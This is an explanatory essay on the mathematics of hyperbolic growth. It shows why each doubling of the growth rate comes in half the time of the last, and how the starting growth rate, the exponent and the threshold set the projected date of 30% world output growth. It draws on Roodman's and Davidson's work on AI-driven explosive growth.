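# Hyperbolic growth: why each doubling of the growth rate comes faster, and what this does to the projected date of explosive growth

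## Growth rates, doublings and hyperbolic growth

In hyperbolic growth, a quantity's percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger. A bank deposit at fixed interest, by contrast, grows by the same percentage every year, whether it holds a hundred dollars or a million. If nothing interferes, a quantity that grows hyperbolically reaches infinity at a definite date. Since 1960 a handful of researchers have fitted this pattern to the long history of world population and world output. It fits well enough that forecasters now use it to ask whether the world economy might one day grow many times faster than it does today.

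The projected date of explosive growth depends heavily on the growth rate at which the projection starts. In a hyperbolic projection, growth takes about 85 years to rise from 2% to 30% a year, but only about 20 years to rise from 7% to 30%. About 65 of the 85 years are spent getting from 2% to 7%, because each doubling of the growth rate takes about half as long as the one before. These figures use an exponent that David Roodman, a researcher at the funder Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), estimated from world output since 10,000 BCE in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman 2020). They are calculated from the core of his equation, without the random shocks and depreciation term of his full model. There is a case for either starting rate today. Income per person in the richest countries has grown at about 2% a year since 1900,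 and Roodman's equation implies growth of roughly 7% for an economy as large as the world's was in 2020.

### Output and its rate of growth

Gross world product (GWP) is the total output of the world economy in a year, adjusted for inflation. *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), the plain-language companion to Roodman's paper, puts it at $74 trillion for 2019, in 1990 dollars. Roodman's series begins in 10,000 BCE at $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times $400 each, the economic historian Angus Maddison's figure for bare subsistence. Most people lived barely above subsistence until about 1800, so the early part of any GWP series mostly reflects population.

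The growth rate of a quantity is its proportional increase per year. Statistical offices report an annual rate, which is this year's output divided by last year's, minus one. Formulas are simpler with a continuous rate, g = (dY/dt)/Y, where Y is output and t is time in years. This rate is how fast output is growing at a given instant, relative to its size at that instant. An annual rate r converts to a continuous one by g = ln(1 + r), where ln is the natural logarithm.

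Annual growth of 30% is therefore continuous growth of 26.2%. The continuous rate is lower because output added early in the year itself grows during the rest of the year, and this compounding makes up the difference. At 2% annual growth the two rates are nearly equal (the continuous rate is 1.98%), and using annual rates in the formula still gives the 85 and 20 years above, to the nearest year. The distinction matters at very high growth, since a continuous rate of 100% is an annual rate of 172%. It also matters when comparing studies, because the economist Michael Kremer's 1993 regressions on world population have compound annual growth rates as their dependent variable, whereas Roodman's model uses continuous rates.

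### Why 30% a year

In this literature, explosive growth usually means annual GWP growth of at least 30%. The threshold comes from Open Philanthropy's work on when "transformative AI" might arrive. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term roughly as AI that brings about a transition comparable to the agricultural or industrial revolution. Because it is hard to say in advance what would count as comparable, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy used a measurable definition in a later draft report, where AI is transformative if it drives GWP to grow at about 20–30% a year, some ten times the current rate.

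If transformative AI is defined by its effect on output, economists' growth forecasts are evidence for or against its arrival. Tom Davidson, a colleague of Cotra's, gives this as the reason for his inquiry in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021). He argues that strong grounds to expect growth of about 3% a year until 2100 would also rule out transformative AI this century. He took the upper end of Cotra's range, 30% a year, as his threshold. The tenfold step from 3% has some precedent in the historical estimates, where GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The exact cut-off is a convention, since an economy growing at 31% a year would not differ in any important way from one growing at 29%.

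The 30% threshold is very high by the standards of ordinary economic forecasting. Davidson (2021), in *Report on Whether AI Could Drive Explosive Economic Growth*, points out that the world economy doubles every 20 to 30 years at about 3% annual growth, and would double every two or three years at 30%. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast 30% annual growth with the economist Daron Acemoglu's view that AI will add less than 2% in total to US output over ten years. Ten years of 30% growth would multiply output almost fourteenfold. Forecasts with much larger effects than Acemoglu's can also stay below the threshold. In a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, at the AI company Anthropic, Jones, Sacher and colleagues (2026) model a scenario they label extreme, in which AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP growth in that scenario reaches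 15% a year.

The 30% threshold also depends on what is being measured. The economist Anton Korinek reviewed Davidson's report, and his first reaction in *Comments on GWP Growth* was to ask "growth in what?", since statisticians defined gross domestic product and its world total from a human point of view. Roodman similarly suggests that future accounting might include the welfare of artificial minds in GWP. The choice of measure would affect what anyone observed if growth crossed the threshold, but not the arithmetic of hyperbolic growth, which works for any measurable quantity.

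### Two things that can double

Talk of "doublings" in this subject is ambiguous, because output can double and so can its growth rate.

In an output doubling, the quantity itself rises to twice its value. GWP doubled between 2000 and 2019, growing about 3.7% a year. Output can double repeatedly while the growth rate stays constant. In Roodman's example, the number of people carrying a virus doubles every week, from two to four to eight, and the growth rate remains 100% a week.

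A growth-rate doubling occurs when the growth rate rises to twice its value, for example from 2% to 4% a year. If an economy with an output of 100 grows by 2% this year and 4% the next, its growth rate has doubled, but its output has risen by only about 6%, to about 106. A hyperbolic model consists mostly of a link between growth-rate doublings and output doublings, which the definitions alone don't provide.

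The phrase "the doubling time is falling" can refer to output or to the growth rate. For output, it means only that growth is getting faster. For the growth rate, it means that each doubling of the rate takes less time than the last, which is a stronger claim and the one that determines the date of explosive growth.

### Distance in log-space

On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal ratios rather than equal differences. Roodman plots GWP on such a scale, so $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion are equally far apart. Anything that grows at a constant rate follows a straight line on this scale. US income per person has grown at about 2% a year since 1870, and its line is nearly straight in a chart that Davidson reproduces. The line for GWP over the last two thousand years bends upward because its growth rate has risen.

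One can also put growth rates on a logarithmic scale. The distance between two growth rates is then the number of doublings that separate them, log₂(g₂/g₁). Going from 2% to 4% covers the same distance as going from 15% to 30%, because each is one doubling, although the first adds two percentage points and the second adds fifteen.

The distance from 2% to 30% growth is 3.9 doublings, and 1.8 of them lie between 2% and 7%. An economy growing at 7% has therefore covered almost half the distance in log-space, but less than a fifth of it in percentage points. In time, it has covered about three quarters (65 of the 85 years). These distances use annual rates. With continuous rates, 30% becomes 26.2% and the whole distance is 3.7 doublings.

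The historical estimates show the same unevenness. The rise from 0.03% to 0.3% and the rise from 0.3% to 3% are each 3.3 doublings, but on the dates Davidson gives, the first took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. He also cautions that the ancient figures are highly uncertain, and when growth is close to zero, a small error in the rate makes a large difference to the number of doublings. If ancient growth was really 0.01% rather than 0.03%, the rate has gone through more than one and a half additional doublings since then.

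### The hyperbolic law

The law behind the 85 and the 20 years says that the growth rate is proportional to some power of output:

g = sY^B

Here s is a positive constant that sets the general pace, and B, the scale exponent, measures how strongly the growth rate rises with size. Roodman describes B as the elasticity of growth to level, meaning that when output is 1% larger, the growth rate is about B per cent (not B percentage points) higher. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05.

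If B is zero, Y^B is always 1, so the growth rate stays at s and growth is exponential. If B is negative, the growth rate falls as output rises. If B is positive, growth is hyperbolic. The name fits most literally when B is 1, because the curve of output against time is then a hyperbola. The table starts three economies at a continuous growth rate of 2% and gives their growth rates as output expands.

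| Output, as a multiple of the start | Growth rate if B = 0 | Growth rate if B = 0.55 | Growth rate if B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2.0% | 2% |
| 2 | 2% | 2.9% | 4% |
| 4 | 2% | 4.3% | 8% |
| 8 | 2% | 6.3% | 16% |
| 16 | 2% | 9.2% | 32% |

When B is 1, the growth rate doubles each time output doubles. When B is 0.55, doubling output multiplies the growth rate by only 1.46, and output has to rise about 3.5-fold for the growth rate to double. These factors are the same at every level of output, so it is natural to measure progress under the law on a log scale. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log g = log s + B log Y, a straight line with slope B.

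Exponential and hyperbolic growth also differ in what happens when two populations are combined. Roodman takes this point from the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, who applied the hyperbolic law to world population in 1960. If two groups each grow exponentially at the same rate, their total grows at that rate too, even if they have no contact. Under the hyperbolic law with B at 0.55, two equal economies that had been isolated would grow 1.46 times as fast after merging as either did alone. Anyone who uses the law must therefore assume some mechanism by which people in a larger system help one another to grow.

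It also commits them to an explosion date, the date at which output becomes infinite. Superexponential growth is the general term for any growth whose rate increases over time. Hyperbolic growth is a kind that has an explosion date, but some other kinds stay finite forever. In the demographer Ronald Lee's 1988 model, population and technology can grow faster and faster without end, but by Roodman's account they never become infinite. Nobody in this literature expects infinite output. Forecasters care about what the law predicts before the explosion date, when growth passes through 10%, 20% and 30%.

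The usual reason for thinking that B might be positive is a feedback loop in which a larger economy has more people and resources to find new ideas, and those ideas enlarge it further. Roodman works through a small example. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, human capital (skills and education) and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to double all four. Doubling the first three is like building a second copy of the economy, which doubles output, and doubling technology doubles what each copy produces, so output rises to 4. Reinvestment in the next generation is four times as large, so each input triples, from 2 to 6. Output therefore grows ninefold (three times three), from 4 to 36, compared with fourfold in the first generation. If technology had stayed at one unit, output would have gone from 1 to 2 to 4, doubling every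 generation, which is exponential growth.

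## Why each doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the last

Under the hyperbolic law, the growth rate doubles every time output grows by a factor of 2^(1/B), or about 3.5 when B is 0.55. An economy growing at 2% has to become 3.5 times as large before it grows at 4%, and then 3.5 times as large again before it grows at 8%. The second expansion takes half as long as the first because the economy is growing twice as fast.

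The growth rate climbs from 2% to 4% during the first expansion and from 4% to 8% during the second. At every matching point, such as when output is 10% above where that expansion began, the economy grows exactly twice as fast in the second expansion as in the first. Each part of the second expansion therefore takes half as long, so the whole expansion does too. Output would need 63 years to grow 3.5-fold at a steady 2%, but because growth speeds up along the way, the first 3.5-fold expansion takes about 45 years and the second about 23.

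The exponent B determines how much output must grow for the growth rate to double, but each doubling takes half as long as the last for any positive B. If B were only 0.1, output would have to rise 1,024-fold for each doubling of the growth rate. Going from 2% to 4% would take 250 years, and going from 4% to 8% would take 125. Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that any positive exponent, however small, is enough to produce infinite values at a finite date. With B at 0.1 and growth starting at 2%, that date is 500 years away.

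### The derivation

The same result follows from the law g = sY^B in a few lines of calculus. Output rises by a proportion g each year and B is the elasticity of growth to level, so the growth rate itself rises by a proportion Bg each year. Multiplying that proportion by g gives the absolute change:

dg/dt = B·g²

With B at 0.55, the growth rate rises by 0.022 percentage points a year when growth is 2%, and four times as fast, by 0.088 points a year, when growth is 4%. Doubling from 4% to 8% requires a rise of four points, compared with two points for doubling from 2% to 4%. Because the rise is twice as large but happens four times as fast, the second doubling takes half as long.

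Output no longer appears in this equation, so the growth rate alone determines how quickly growth accelerates. In *Oscillatory Finite-Time Singularities in Finance, Population and Rupture*, Ide and Sornette derive an equation of the same form for human population and conclude that population becomes infinite in such a model because its growth rate does.

The equation is easiest to solve for 1/g, the number of years output would take to double if it kept growing by its current absolute amount each year. At 2% growth that is 50 years, and at 4% it is 25. The rate of change of 1/g is −(dg/dt)/g², which equals −B, so 1/g falls by a constant B years every year.

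For the growth rate g to double, 1/g has to fall by half, a drop of 1/(2g). 1/g falls by B each year, so this takes 1/(2Bg) years. Each doubling starts with g twice as large as at the start of the last, so it takes half as long.

Ide and Sornette give an engineering example with the same mathematics. A constant force stretches a rod. As the rod thins, the stress on it (the force divided by the cross-section) rises, so it thins faster. In the simplest version of their model, where the rod stretches at a rate proportional to the stress, the cross-section shrinks by a constant amount per unit of time until nothing is left. The stress doubles each time the cross-section halves, and each halving takes half as long as the one before because it removes half as much area. The cross-section corresponds to 1/g and the stress to g.

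### From 2% to 32% in four doublings

The table shows four doublings of the growth rate with B = 0.55. The rates are continuously compounded, so the last one, 32%, corresponds to annual growth of about 38%.

| Growth rate | Years taken | Years since the start | Output, as a multiple of the start | Years left before the explosion date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% to 4% | 45.5 | 45.5 | 3.5 | 45.5 |
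| 4% to 8% | 22.7 | 68.2 | 12.4 | 22.7 |
| 8% to 16% | 11.4 | 79.5 | 44 | 11.4 |
| 16% to 32% | 5.7 | 85.2 | 155 | 5.7 |

The first doubling takes more than half of the 85 years, and the first two take 80% of them. The growth rate rises by six percentage points in the first 68 years and by another 24 in the next 17, so for most of the period the economy would look only moderately unusual to someone living through it.

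The last column shows that each doubling of the growth rate takes exactly as long as the time left after it, so each doubling uses up half of the time that was left before the explosion date. This is true for every positive value of B.

### The explosion date

If the growth rate kept doubling without limit, the doubling times would form a geometric series, 45.5 + 22.7 + 11.4 + 5.7 and so on, in which each term is half the one before. The series adds up to twice its first term, here 90.9 years. In general, the first term is 1/(2Bg), so the sum is 1/(Bg), which is also the time 1/g takes to fall to zero at a rate of B per year. Roodman gives the time to explosion as Y₀^(−B)/(sB), where Y₀ is output at the start. This equals 1/(Bg) because the growth rate at the start is sY₀^B.

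Rearranging the formula gives the growth rate at any moment from the number of years left until output becomes infinite: g = 1/(B × years left). With B at 0.55, continuous growth is 18% a year when ten years are left and 182% when one year is left, whatever the initial growth rate. The date when annual growth passes 30% is therefore always close to the date when the formula gives infinite output. At this value of B, they are seven years apart.

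Output rises about 66-fold each time the remaining time shrinks to a tenth. Roodman's plain-language essay illustrates this with a fitted line that reaches infinity in 2047. The line puts output at $500 trillion ten years before that date, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046 and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later. Each figure is about sixty times the one before it. Roodman presents the sequence as a paradox because a formula that fits the past well leads to an impossible future.

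No real economy could complete infinitely many doublings, so the explosion date is best read as the date by which the law must have stopped holding. What happens at the end doesn't affect the earlier part of the projection. If growth stopped accelerating at 32%, the projection for the 85 years before that would be unchanged.

### Output doublings shrink by a different ratio

Each doubling of the growth rate takes half as long as the last, while output doublings usually shorten by less than half. Each time output doubles, the growth rate is multiplied by 2^B, so the next output doubling takes 2^(−B) times as long as the last. If B is 0.55, that ratio is 0.68. Starting from 2% growth, successive output doublings take 28.8, 19.7, 13.4 and 9.2 years, while growth-rate doublings take 45.5, 22.7, 11.4 and 5.7 years. Both series add up to 90.9 years because they describe the same path.

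Doublings of output and doublings of the growth rate speed up by the same ratio only when B is 1, in which case each doubling takes half as long as the last. When B is above 1, each doubling of output takes less than half as long as the last. Kremer's estimate of B for world population, which Roodman reports as 1.22, implies that each doubling of population takes 43% as long as the one before.

Popular accounts often describe hyperbolic growth through doublings of output, which are easy to confuse with doublings of the growth rate. The Slate Star Codex essay *1960* charts how long the world economy took to double at different dates and identifies the singularity with the point at which that time reaches zero. This is correct, since each output doubling takes a fixed share of the time left before the explosion date. When B is 0.55, that share is 32%, whereas a doubling of the growth rate takes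 half the remaining time. Someone who saw a first output doubling of 28.8 years and assumed that each later one would take half as long as the last would expect the explosion after about 58 years, which is 33 years too early.

Another easy mistake is to treat equal additions as doublings. Johansen and Sornette list the years in which world population reached each new billion: 1804, 1927, 1960, 1974, 1987 and 1999. The gaps shrink from 123 years to 12, but they would shrink under exponential growth too, because adding a billion people to five billion requires a smaller percentage increase than adding a billion to one billion.

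World population took 123 years to go from one billion to two, and 47 years to go from two billion to four. The second doubling took 38% as long as the first, which under the hyperbolic law corresponds to an exponent of about 1.4, though two doublings give little basis for an estimate. At that ratio, the next doubling would have taken 18 years, and population would have reached eight billion in 1992. It had reached only six billion by 1999. Roodman notes that the population growth rate peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968 and has since fallen by half.

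### Other ways for growth to accelerate

Growth can accelerate without its doublings getting shorter. To compare different patterns, suppose that the growth rate changes according to

dg/dt = k·g^p

where k is a positive constant and p says how strongly the acceleration depends on the growth rate already reached. The hyperbolic law is the case where p is 2 and k is B. Starting from a growth rate twice as high makes the distance to the next doubling twice as long, and it multiplies the speed by 2^p. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the last.

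The table compares three values of p. In each case the growth rate starts at 2% and takes 45.5 years to reach 4%.

| How the growth rate rises | 2% to 4% | 4% to 8% | 8% to 16% | 16% to 32% | Total years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By the same number of points each year (p = 0) | 45.5 | 90.9 | 181.8 | 363.6 | 682 |
| By the same proportion each year (p = 1) | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 45.5 | 182 |
| In proportion to its own square (p = 2) | 45.5 | 22.7 | 11.4 | 5.7 | 85 |

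Growth accelerates in all three rows, and the first doubling of the growth rate looks the same in all three economies. After that, the economies take between 40 and 637 more years to reach 32% growth.

A falling output doubling time doesn't show that growth is hyperbolic either. In the first row, each doubling of the growth rate takes longer than the last, but successive output doublings still get shorter, taking about 27, 19, 16 and 14 years. In the hyperbolic row, they take 29, 20, 13 and 9 years. After two doublings of output, you could not tell the two economies apart with slightly noisy data.

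The middle row, in which the growth rate rises exponentially, is the dividing line. Output there is a double exponential, which grows faster and faster but is finite at every date. This pattern arises most simply when the growth rate rises by a fixed number of percentage points each time output doubles. If it rises by one point per doubling, then going from 2% to 4% takes two doublings of output, and going from 4% to 8% takes four. The second step requires twice as many doublings, but the economy is growing twice as fast, so each step takes about 48 years.

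Lee's 1988 model of population and technology has this form. According to Roodman, the possibility of infinity returned when Kremer adapted the model and assumed, as economists commonly do, that economies reinvest their output and that inputs combine by multiplication. Both models contain a feedback between people and ideas, but whether it leads to a finite explosion date depends on the mathematical form the modeller gives it.

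The economist William Nordhaus has studied another case that fits the middle row, in which capital can replace labour and technology improves at a fixed rate for reasons outside the model. In the long run, output in such an economy is roughly technology times capital. If people save a constant share of output, and depreciation is small enough to ignore, capital grows at a rate proportional to the level of technology. If technology improves by 1.5% a year, the growth rate of capital keeps doubling every 46 years. The doublings would get shorter only if technology improved faster as the economy grew.

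*Economic growth under transformative AI*, by Trammell and Korinek, uses the term "Type I growth explosion" when the growth rate rises without limit over time, and "Type II" when output becomes infinite in finite time. The terms follow earlier work by the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. The first two rows of the table are Type I and the third is Type II. A Type II explosion can occur even if each doubling of the growth rate takes more than half as long as the last. If p is 1.5, for example, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last, and the doubling times still add up to a finite total.

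When p is above 2, the growth rate becomes infinite so abruptly that output is still finite when it happens. Johansen and Sornette construct a case in which a population that starts at 1 has reached only 2.7 when its growth rate becomes infinite. Close to that moment, p is 3, and each doubling of the growth rate takes a quarter as long as the last.

Groth, Koch and Steger (2009), in *When economic growth is less than exponential*, propose a family of growth paths that follow the hyperbolic equation with its sign reversed. The growth rate falls at a percentage rate proportional to the growth rate itself, so each halving takes twice as long as the last. Their "damping coefficient" is −B. A coefficient of 0 gives exponential growth, and a coefficient of 1 gives arithmetic growth, where output rises by the same amount every year.

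Groth and colleagues fitted the formula to income per person in a sample of rich countries after the Second World War and found coefficients between 0.17 for the United Kingdom and 1.43 for Germany. On the German figures, growth of 12.4% in 1951 would halve in under six years, again in another 11, and a third time in another 23. They do not claim that the formula describes the data better than a gradual return to exponential growth would. They treat the explosive case, where the coefficient is negative, as relevant only to temporary phases because it leads to infinite output.

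Telling these patterns apart requires dates for at least two successive rises of the same proportion. The growth rate of world output rose tenfold to 0.3%, then tenfold again to 3%. On Davidson's dates, the first rise took about 6,400 years and the second about 500. If the growth rate had risen by the same number of points each year, the second rise would have taken 64,000 years. If it had risen by the same proportion each year, the second rise would have taken another 6,400 years, and under the hyperbolic law it would have taken 640. As far as one can trust the ancient figures, the long-run record is much closer to the hyperbolic pattern than to either of the others.

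A third tenfold rise in the growth rate, taking a tenth as long as the second, would have brought growth to 30% a year by about 1960, but world output has never grown at anything close to that rate. The comparison is rough because it relies on the dates at which an uneven series first crossed each level. Even so, the pattern that fits the two steps before 1900 cannot be assumed to hold for the period since.

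### Depreciation and very low growth

The pure hyperbolic law always gives positive growth, even for a tiny economy. Real economies also lose things: buildings decay, people die and knowledge disappears. Roodman's full model therefore includes a constant depreciation rate, here called d. Without the random shocks, the growth rate becomes

g = sY^B − d

An economy of size (d/s)^(1/B) now stagnates, because new investment exactly replaces what is lost. In a smaller economy, losses exceed investment, so output falls, investment falls with it, and the economy keeps shrinking. A larger economy grows at an accelerating rate towards an explosion date. The stagnation point is unstable, since any small disturbance starts the economy either shrinking or growing.

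Roodman's fit to a series that begins in 1 million BCE puts depreciation at about 0.004% a year, which he considers implausibly low for physical capital but possible if the essential stock is ideas. With his other estimates, this puts the threshold at about $77 million a year, the output of fewer than 200,000 people living at subsistence. He puts world output in 1 million BCE at $50 million, which is below the threshold, so when he includes random shocks, an economy that starts there has a 97.8% chance of never exploding. To explain why humanity got through anyway, he suggests that either it was lucky, and only a lucky species would be around to ask, or the model leaves out too much, such as the effect of language.

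A larger simulation shows how sharp the threshold can be. Roodman models four inputs (technology, capital, population and human capital), each with its own depreciation rate. Population starts at 1 and the other three start at a shared lower value. If that value is 0.03107, depreciation keeps the economy in a poverty trap, but if it is 0.03117, about 0.3% higher, the economy stays nearly static for millennia and then explodes around 1800.

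Depreciation also changes the halving rule at low growth rates. With a depreciation rate d, the equation for the growth rate g becomes dg/dt = B·g·(g + d). When g is much larger than d, this is close to B·g², so each doubling takes about half as long as the last. When g is much smaller than d, it is close to B·d·g, so doublings take equal time, as in the middle row of the table. Going back in time, growth-rate doublings therefore get longer only up to a limit, which is about 34,000 years in Roodman's million-year fit.

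For modern economies, the size of the effect depends on the depreciation rate. At 1% a year, far above Roodman's estimate, the four doublings from 2% to 32% would take 33, 19, 10 and 5 years. The first takes 33 years rather than 45.5 because an economy that grows 2% after losing 1% must be growing 3% before losses, and the 3% is the part that accelerates. At 0.004% a year, depreciation shortens the first doubling by less than a month.

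## How the starting growth rate sets the time to explosive growth

Under the hyperbolic law, 1/g falls by B every year. An economy that starts with growth rate g₀ reaches a threshold g* once 1/g has fallen from 1/g₀ to 1/g*, and the time this takes is

T = (1/B)(1/g₀ − 1/g*)

If growth starts at 2% a year and the threshold for explosive growth is 30%, the continuous growth rate g has to rise from 1.98% to 26.2%, so 1/g has to fall from 50.5 years to 3.8. If 1/g falls by 0.55 each year, that drop of 46.7 takes 85 years.

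The table gives the time to 30% from five starting rates, with B at 0.55 and no depreciation.

| Starting rate | Growth-rate doublings to 30% | Years to 30% | Output when growth reaches 30%, as a multiple of the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.9 | 85 | 110 |
| 3% | 3.3 | 55 | 53 |
| 3.5% | 3.1 | 46 | 40 |
| 5% | 2.6 | 30 | 21 |
| 7% | 2.1 | 20 | 12 |

Starting rates of 2%, 3% and 3.5% would all look like normal growth, but they put the date of 30% growth up to 39 years apart. The same error in the starting rate shifts the date far more when the rate is low. Lowering the starting rate by one percentage point adds 30 years for an economy that starts at 3%, but only about four for one that starts at 7%. An economy that starts at 1.9% rather than 2% needs almost five more years, about as long as it will later take to go from 17% to 30%.

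The explosion date shifts by just as much. Johansen and Sornette call this kind of singularity "movable", a mathematical term meaning that the initial condition sets its date. Two economies with the same B can therefore have explosion dates centuries apart.

### Twice the distance takes more than twice the time

On a log scale, a growth rate of 7.7% a year is halfway between 2% and 30%, since the rate multiplies by 3.9 in each half. An economy growing at 7.7% takes another 17 years to reach 30%. An economy growing at 2% has twice as far to go on that scale, but takes 85 years, almost five times as long.

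As with single doublings, the first half takes 3.9 times as long as the second because the economy grows 3.9 times as slowly. More generally, the first half of the log-distance takes up this share of the total time:

1/(1 + √(g₀/g*))

When the growth rate rises from 2% to 30%, the share is 79%, or 67 of the 85 years. When it rises from 7% to 30%, the share is 67%. The share falls towards one half only when the starting rate is already close to the threshold.

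If every doubling of the growth rate took the same time, time would be proportional to log-distance. The two halves would then take equally long, and halving the starting rate would add the same number of years whatever that rate was. Suppose such an economy takes 20 years to go from 7% to 30%, as the hyperbolic one does. That is 2.1 doublings at nine and a half years each, so it would need 37 years from 2%. The hyperbolic economy needs 85. If the growth rate instead rose by the same number of percentage points each year, and again took 20 years to go from 7% to 30%, it would need only 24 years from 2%, because the stretch from 2% to 7% is just five of the 28 points. An error in the starting rate therefore shifts the projected date slightly under one pattern of acceleration and greatly under another, even when both patterns take the same time to go from 7% to 30%.

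### Which number matters most

Each of the formula's three inputs affects T differently. The next table varies them one at a time, from a baseline with a starting growth rate of 3.5%, close to the average growth of world output over the two decades before 2020.

| Case | Years to the threshold |
|---|---|
| Start at 3.5%, B = 0.55, threshold 30% | 46 |
| Start at 2% | 85 |
| Start at 7% | 20 |
| B = 0.43 | 59 |
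| B = 0.63 | 40 |
| Threshold of 20% | 43 |
| Threshold of 50% | 48 |
| Infinite output | 53 |

Varying the starting growth rate changes the time to explosive growth by 65 years, compared with 19 years for the exponent and 10 for the threshold, even though the threshold ranges from 20% to infinity. Cotra's definition of transformative AI gave a range of 20–30% growth, and Davidson's choice of the top of that range adds only three years.

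Halving the starting growth rate more than doubles the time to reach 30% growth. Starting from 4%, the economy takes 39 years, and starting from 2% it takes 85, which is seven years more than double. Halving the starting rate exactly doubles the time to infinite output, but the final stretch, from 30% growth to infinite output, takes seven years in both cases. All of the added time therefore comes before growth reaches 30%.

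T is inversely proportional to B, so lowering B by 10% makes T about 11% longer. The two values in the table, 0.43 and 0.63, are the lowest and highest that Roodman obtained when he varied the length of his series and the spacing of the data after 1950. They differ by more than the standard error of 0.05 on his preferred estimate might imply, but choosing between them still changes T much less than choosing between starting growth rates of 2% and 7%.

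Changing the data usually changes both B and the implied starting growth rate, and the change in the starting rate can have the larger effect on the date. When Roodman begins his series in 1 million BCE and uses annual data after 1950, B falls from 0.55 to 0.52 and the median explosion date moves from 2047 to 2060. With the same growth rate in 2019, the lower B would delay the explosion by only about two years, and the other eleven come from the lower starting rate. If we ignore random shocks, the formula and the two dates imply 2019 growth of about 6.5% in the preferred fit (2047) and 4.7% in the other (2060).

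B and the starting growth rate can move the projected date in opposite directions. To check his data, Roodman ended his series in 2000 and compared it with an older one by the economist Brad De Long. Using De Long's figures lowered the estimate of B from 0.60 to 0.52, which alone would mean a later explosion. But the median date moved nine years earlier, from 2031 to 2022, because the fit to De Long's figures implies growth of about 9% in 2000, compared with 5% in the fit to Roodman's. An estimate of B is therefore very little help in projecting a date without a starting growth rate.

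### The objection from infinite output

Every starting rate in the first table leads to infinite output within a century. The economist Robert Solow, who developed a model of steady growth in the 1950s, thought this absurd. He could accept that output would eventually pass any limit, but not that it would do so "before Christmas". Davidson, who quotes the remark, addresses the general objection that if a model predicts something impossible, its other predictions should not be trusted either.

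With B at 0.55, infinite output comes only seven years after 30% growth. Even if those seven years are physically impossible, an economy that starts at 2% growth is still projected to reach 30% after 85 years.

Davidson replies that scientific theories commonly hold only within limits. Newton's mechanics fails for objects moving close to the speed of light, but engineers can safely use it for slower ones. He also gives an independent reason to expect the growth feedback to fail late rather than early. Reinvestment can raise future output only until people use every resource in the best possible way. This limit explains why output will never be infinite, but gives little reason to think the economy has already reached it. He adds that a forecast of explosive growth doesn't depend on infinite output, since some models, such as Nordhaus's, predict explosive growth while keeping output finite.

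Roodman finds three neglected facts that would prevent the infinity. Some would change the date of 30% growth much more than others.

Roodman's first candidate is the smoothness of calculus, which treats innovation as infinitely many tiny steps that each spread around the world at once. Real innovations take time to adopt. A computer simulation that moves in finite steps never reaches infinity, though it produces numbers too large for the machine to store. He suggests that the smooth approximation may be good enough when growth is 1% a year but not when it is 1% an hour. Under the hyperbolic law with B at 0.55, growth reaches 1% an hour about a week before the explosion date. Coarser steps make a modest difference earlier on. If a year's growth depended only on output at the start of that year, growth would take about 89 years to rise from 2% to 30%, instead of 85. Longer delays between an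 idea and its use would add more time.

The second is people's choices about how much to consume and how much to invest. Roodman's model holds the rate of reinvestment fixed, but real people would respond to a radically changing economy and might see the change coming. He considers fixed rates fairly harmless in a model that settles into steady growth, and more of a problem in one that doesn't. How much such a response matters depends on when it comes. If people halve the share of output they reinvest, they halve the growth rate at that moment. Doing this when growth has reached 15% delays 30% growth by 13 years, while doing it at the start, when growth is 2%, delays it by 92 years.

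The third is natural resources. The economy depends on a limited flow of usable energy from the sun and the earth's interior. In Roodman's multi-input model, a fixed stock of resources slows growth but doesn't prevent an explosion. He then ran a version in which resources renew themselves slowly and production uses them up. The slow renewal made the take-off happen about a thousand years earlier. As the economy took off, it exhausted its resources, and output fell to zero. He hopes this is unrealistic, partly because nobody in the simulation reacts to the depletion. But he thinks it shows that a model can reproduce accelerating growth without ending in infinity, so the infinities in simpler versions are no reason to dismiss the whole family of models.

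### Limits that bind before 30%

Limits to growth leave the date of 30% growth unchanged only if they arrive after it. Johansen and Sornette treat a singularity as an idealisation that doesn't occur in nature but can "foreshadow an important transition or change of regime". They expect the transition to begin before the singular date, because the approach to infinity is rounded off in any finite system.

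Growth can stop accelerating long before the projected singularity. Johansen and Sornette put the singularity for both world population and the world economy at 2052, give or take ten years, but population growth peaked in 1970. They describe this gap of about 80 years as a small departure because it is only 4% of the two thousand years they studied, but it matters a great deal for whether an economy reaches 30% growth. An economy that follows the hyperbolic law with B at 0.55 is growing at only 2.3% a year when it is 80 years from its explosion date. If its growth stopped accelerating then, as population growth did, it would never come near 30%.

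Population is an imperfect guide here, because its growth slowed for reasons other than a lack of physical resources. Davidson notes that birth rates in developed countries fell as people became richer. But the example still shows that a hyperbolic trend can be interrupted well before it reaches its singularity.

Whether physical limits would prevent explosive growth depends on how much larger the economy must become to reach it. An economy that starts at 2% has to become 110 times as large before it grows at 30% a year. A ceiling at a thousand times present output would not prevent this, because growth would pass 100% a year before output reached the ceiling. A ceiling at ten times present output would stop the acceleration at a little over 7%. An economy that starts at 7% only has to become twelve times as large, and its growth would reach 27% under the tenfold ceiling. A higher starting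 rate therefore brings the date closer and makes the forecast less vulnerable to physical limits.

Other obstacles would limit the speed of growth rather than the size of the economy. Davidson suggests that regulation, the extraction and transport of materials, slow physical experiments, and the pace at which people adjust to change could limit growth even after AI systems have replaced human workers. He also gives some evidence that fast growth is possible. China's economy grew by an average of 9.5% a year between 1979 and 2018, though it was catching up with richer countries. Some businesses grow at 30% a year under human management, and bacteria in ideal conditions can double in ten minutes. None of these examples is a whole economy growing at 30%, and he calls the arguments on both sides speculative. He thinks there is a less than 50% chance that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth.

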